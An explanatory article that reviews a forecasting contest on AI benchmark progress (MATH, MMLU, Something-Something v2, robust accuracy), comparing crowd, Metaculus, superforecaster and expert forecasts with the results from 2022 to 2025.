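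Competition may not be the only reason forecasters don't share their reasoning, since writing explanations also takes time. Sharing can also benefit them, because others may point out their mistakes. Appeals to goodwill sometimes work too. Sempere reports that people shared more on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a Georgetown University research centre, after its organisers asked them to.

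Lifland also complained that the questions mainly tested whether people could extend a trend and draw a suitable curve around it. He suggested instead having people who expected advanced AI soon debate people who expected it much later, then writing questions about their most important disagreements.

### What a forecast earned

Each of the six questions had a prize pool of $5,000 in total across the four years, which makes $30,000 for the contest. The yearly total rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. If it rose evenly, it was $6,000 for 2023 and $9,000 for 2024, and the four amounts add up to $30,000. The table is also based on the assumptions that each year's money was split equally among the six questions and that 65 people answered each one.

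| Year | Total prizes | Prize pool per question | Average per participant per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,000 | $500 | $8 |
| 2023 | $6,000 (inferred) | $1,000 (inferred) | $15 |
| 2024 | $9,000 (inferred) | $1,500 (inferred) | $23 |
| 2025 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $31 |

Steinhardt calculated that forecasters would earn an average of about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. The prize pool for 2022 was smaller, so that year's average was about $8. An average forecaster who spent five hours on a 2022 question could therefore expect about $1.50 an hour. Good forecasters could expect more, but the amount depended on an unpublished rule for sharing the prizes.

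Forecasters who entered in 2021 would wait almost four years for the 2025 results, and the larger prizes for later years partly made up for this. Hypermind was testing another solution in a $30,000 contest on COVID-19 vaccinations by 2029. It planned to ask the same question repeatedly and pay people whose forecasts came close to the crowd's next forecast, so they could earn money before anyone knew the answer. But this rewards people for predicting the crowd, even when they think the crowd will be wrong.

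Steinhardt wondered whether the prizes had been too small to make people try hard. He paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. That was roughly five times the total Hypermind prize money for the MATH question for 2022.

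## What was forecast and what happened, 2022 to 2025

When the first questions closed on 30 June 2022, the best published score on MATH was 50.3%, while the crowd had forecast 12.7%. The crowd also underestimated MMLU by about ten points. Its forecasts for the other two benchmarks were within four points of the results, too low for Something-Something v2 and too high for robust accuracy.

| Cut-off | Benchmark | Crowd forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome |
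|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 2021 | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 2021 | 67.5% |
| June 2022 | Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 2021 | 75.3% |
| June 2022 | Robust accuracy | 70.4% | 2021 | 66.6% |
| June 2023 | MATH | 21% | 2021 | 69.6% |
| June 2023 | MATH | 64.1% | July 2022 | 69.6% |
| June 2023 | MMLU | 72.5% | July 2022 | 86.4% |
| June 2024 | MATH | 31% | 2021 | At least 84.3% if tools count (unofficial) |
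| June 2025 | MATH | 52% | 2021 | At least 94.8% (unofficial) |

The forecasts in the table are the crowd's central estimates. Hypermind was still taking revised forecasts in July 2022, so the final forecasts for 2023 may differ a little from these.

### How bad the first year's misses were

The crowd expressed too little uncertainty about MATH and MMLU, and both results fell outside its 90% credible intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, it thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The results for the other two benchmarks were inside the intervals but towards the edges of the crowd's distributions.

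If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four errors independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been:

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

The misses were probably not independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the two together are weaker evidence of bad calibration than the 5% figure implies. The size of the MATH miss is harder to excuse, because the crowd expected the score to rise by 5.8 points and it rose by 43.4.

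Steinhardt and Lifland, who had both doubted the crowd's MATH forecasts in 2021, did worse. Lifland later called his own prediction "quite poor".

### Minerva and the cut-off date

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Google built it by further training an existing model, PaLM, on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. Google's tool for collecting web text kept the formulas, which earlier tools had often removed. Minerva wrote out its working step by step and attempted each problem many times, and Google scored the most common final answer.

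This last step, called majority voting, works because wrong attempts can produce many different answers, while correct attempts tend to agree. It added almost 17 points to Minerva's score, which would otherwise have been about 33%, still far above anything the crowd considered likely.

Google published the result on the day of the deadline. The best score before then was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, on 29 June, the crowd would have seemed too optimistic about AI, because its forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high.

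Timing explains only part of the crowd's error. In 2021 the crowd expected accuracy on MATH to reach 52% in June 2025, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early. Moving the deadline by a day would have corrected the forecast for 2022 but not those for the three later years.

A forecaster could have expected a low score in 2022 and still been well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster thought that breakthroughs would arrive at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one within t years would be 1 − e^(−t/2), which is 39% after one year and 86% after four. The forecaster's median for the first year would still be low, since a year without a breakthrough is more likely than not, but a high score would not be very surprising. The crowd's mistake was to give a high score almost no probability.

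### The revised forecasts for 2023

By July 2022 everyone knew about Minerva, and three groups of forecasts for June 2023 were available for comparison: Hypermind's, Metaculus' and Steinhardt's own.

Steinhardt forecast MATH scores in several ways. He put the rise since March 2021 at about 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85% if it continued. Scores on other benchmarks had often risen quickly soon after release and then slowed, so he assumed 60% of that rate and got 71%. He got the same figure from a list of possible improvements to Minerva. The largest was a better way of choosing among its attempts, since a smaller version of Minerva produced a correct solution within its first 256 attempts for at least 68% of problems.

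Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would publish anything relevant. Language models that set broad records had appeared about 1.7 times a year. If they appear at random, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed that major work on mathematics appeared 1.1 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of a year without any. If the two were independent, 6% of years would have neither. He thought they were probably correlated, and that a laboratory might not test a new model on MATH, so he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

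Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH was 71%, which he raised to 73% after seeing that Metaculus' forecasters had 74%. His median for MMLU was 82%, also close to Metaculus'. Hypermind's forecasters were much lower on both, at 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU.

The outcomes were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of GPT-4. Steinhardt's MATH forecast was slightly too high and his MMLU forecast slightly too low, with the MMLU result at the 66th percentile of his distribution. He judged Metaculus's forecasts slightly better than his own and Hypermind's clearly the worst. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH, where its fairly narrow distribution contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution.

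The second miss is more embarrassing than the first because Steinhardt had written publicly in July that 72.5% seemed too low, since combining two existing models would already give about 74%, and Hypermind's forecasters had almost a month to react. One participant suspected that some forecasts were left over from 2021, and also thought that Hypermind's display of current scores encouraged people who knew little about a benchmark to forecast close to those scores. Either could explain why the crowd's forecasts moved too little.

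Two questions are too few to establish that Steinhardt or Metaculus was well calibrated, and since he had adjusted his MATH forecast towards theirs, their success there is not fully independent. His written reasoning gives a further check. He attributed about 18 points of the rise on MATH to the following causes:

- 8 points from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions that had led to correct answers;
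- 5 points from its larger size;
- 4 points from a better balance between its size and the amount of training text;
- 2 points from more training data overall;
- a loss of 1 point from less training on mathematics than Minerva had received.

These are guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it built GPT-4. Steinhardt had listed most of the gains in advance and estimated their sizes roughly correctly. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects.

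### Results for 2024 and 2025

Hypermind and Steinhardt do not appear to have published official outcomes for the last two years. Metaculus had copied the MATH and MMLU questions, and the text of its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* specifies that the answers should match Hypermind's. But Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025 and was still unresolved in October. The corresponding MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), was still unresolved in November.

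The June 2024 answer for MATH is missing, but it must be at least as high as any earlier score that counts, because the state of the art cannot fall. GPT-4 with the ability to run code had reached 84.3% by August 2023. If that result doesn't count, the minimum is the previous year's 69.6%, still more than twice the 31% that the crowd forecast in 2021.

The contest's crowd forecast a best MATH score of 52% for June 2025. Barnett's separate Metaculus question about the best score before 1 January 2025 resolved at 94.8%. OpenAI's model o1 had reached about 95% in September 2024.

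Metaculus' forecasters did much better once they had seen Minerva. In July 2022 their median forecasts for MATH were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025, so they underestimated the 2025 result by at least seven points. For MMLU they expected 88% and 93% for the same years. The best MMLU score was at least 86.4% at both cut-offs. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models were scoring above 90% by January 2026. Metaculus' MMLU forecasts were therefore probably close, and may have been slightly high.

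Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU. There are no official results for Something-Something v2 or robust accuracy after 2022, so it is unclear whether robust accuracy was still below its forecast in 2025.

### Whether the forecasters or the subject caused the misses

After the first year, Steinhardt asked whether AI progress had really been surprising or whether his forecasters had been bad at the task. They may have done poorly because they earned little, Hypermind limited the width of their probability distributions, and most of their experience was probably in geopolitics.

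Samotsvety also underestimated progress on MATH, though none of these explanations applied to its forecast. Steinhardt had chosen the group for its record and its interest in AI, paid it well, and let it draw any distribution it liked. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The group had thus given only about a 25% chance to a higher score in 2026, and it presumably thought 50% by 2022 much less likely.

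Forecasters might still have done better. A reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out that few people had tried to build a model for MATH by 2021, which was a reason to expect large gains once they did. LAMBADA, another test of language models, had also set a precedent, with the best score rising from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted to saying so in hindsight.

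Hypermind, Metaculus and Steinhardt answered the same MMLU question for 2023 within a month of each other, and only Hypermind's crowd missed badly. The subject was equally hard for all three, so the miss seems to have been specific to Hypermind. The first year's MATH result, by contrast, surprised nearly everyone who had recorded a forecast.

A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022 and tried to change each other's minds. They also forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. The superforecasters initially gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55%, apparently because they had not heard about Minerva, which nearly reached that score while they were forecasting, but they later raised their estimates. The AI experts' median forecast was about 80%, close to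 Steinhardt's for 2024, but they gave less probability to very high scores.

In 2023 Steinhardt could not yet settle these forecasts, so he compared them with Metaculus' newer ones and ranked the experts above the superforecasters. The results supported him. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the organisation that ran the tournament, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened:

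| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised every time, though they too had thought each outcome less likely than not. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 settled questions, so general forecasting skill evidently didn't carry over well to AI benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

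Metaculus did well in 2023, but its forecasts were only slightly better than chance on average in a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Prieto (2023) analysed 69 settled questions from it in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. Since the errors went in both directions, a general belief that AI would move slowly can't explain them.

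*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, overstates what Steinhardt's comparisons showed when it cites them as finding that AI experts and superforecasters "systematically underestimated progress". Steinhardt had only anecdotes about what most AI experts expected for the first year, and his own MATH forecast for the second year was too high.

### Whether forecasters still underestimate AI

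Some forecasters have since become quite accurate over short periods. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI, on what models would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
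| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They expected much more from AI than most people do, and half of them thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Even so, forecasting only one year ahead, they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

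Other groups have kept underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts from a panel that includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd, a member of the panel, predicted in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters were again further off than AI experts.

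People can also overestimate AI progress. Lifland, whose 2021 forecasts had been lower than the crowd's, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. *2025 in AI predictions* also found that notable predictions about that year had mostly been too high, although people who publish bold predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Superforecasters and many experts have continued to underestimate AI progress, but one can no longer assume that everyone who forecasts AI does.

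### Robustness and progress in safety

Robust accuracy was the only one of the four benchmarks on which the crowd overestimated progress in 2022, which made Steinhardt worry that safety was falling behind. A later online discussion of AI risk cited the result as an "isolated, but illustrative" example of the same problem.

The shortfall against the forecast is weak evidence for this, because it was only 3.8 points and the result was inside the crowd's 90% credible interval. The score itself is stronger evidence, because it barely improved in a year. The best model withstood attacks on about two thirds of the images in mid-2021 and on 66.6% a year later.

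But the kind of data may matter as much as the difference between capabilities and safety. The two benchmarks with the greatest surprises both test language models. Something-Something v2, which uses video, also measures a capability, but its result exceeded the forecast by only 2.3 points. The forecast error for robust accuracy differs from the error for MATH by about 41 points and from the error for Something-Something v2 by about six. The year's results are consistent with much faster progress in language models than in image and video models, and a single safety benchmark made of images cannot rule that out.

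Robust accuracy may also have improved slowly because few people with large resources were working on it. Companies have commercial reasons to build better general language models, and these raise MMLU scores without any special work on the test. Robust accuracy improves mainly when researchers set out to defend image classifiers against attacks. To distinguish a lack of effort from the difficulty of the problem, the contest would have needed several safety benchmarks, including some for language models, and a record of how much work went into each.
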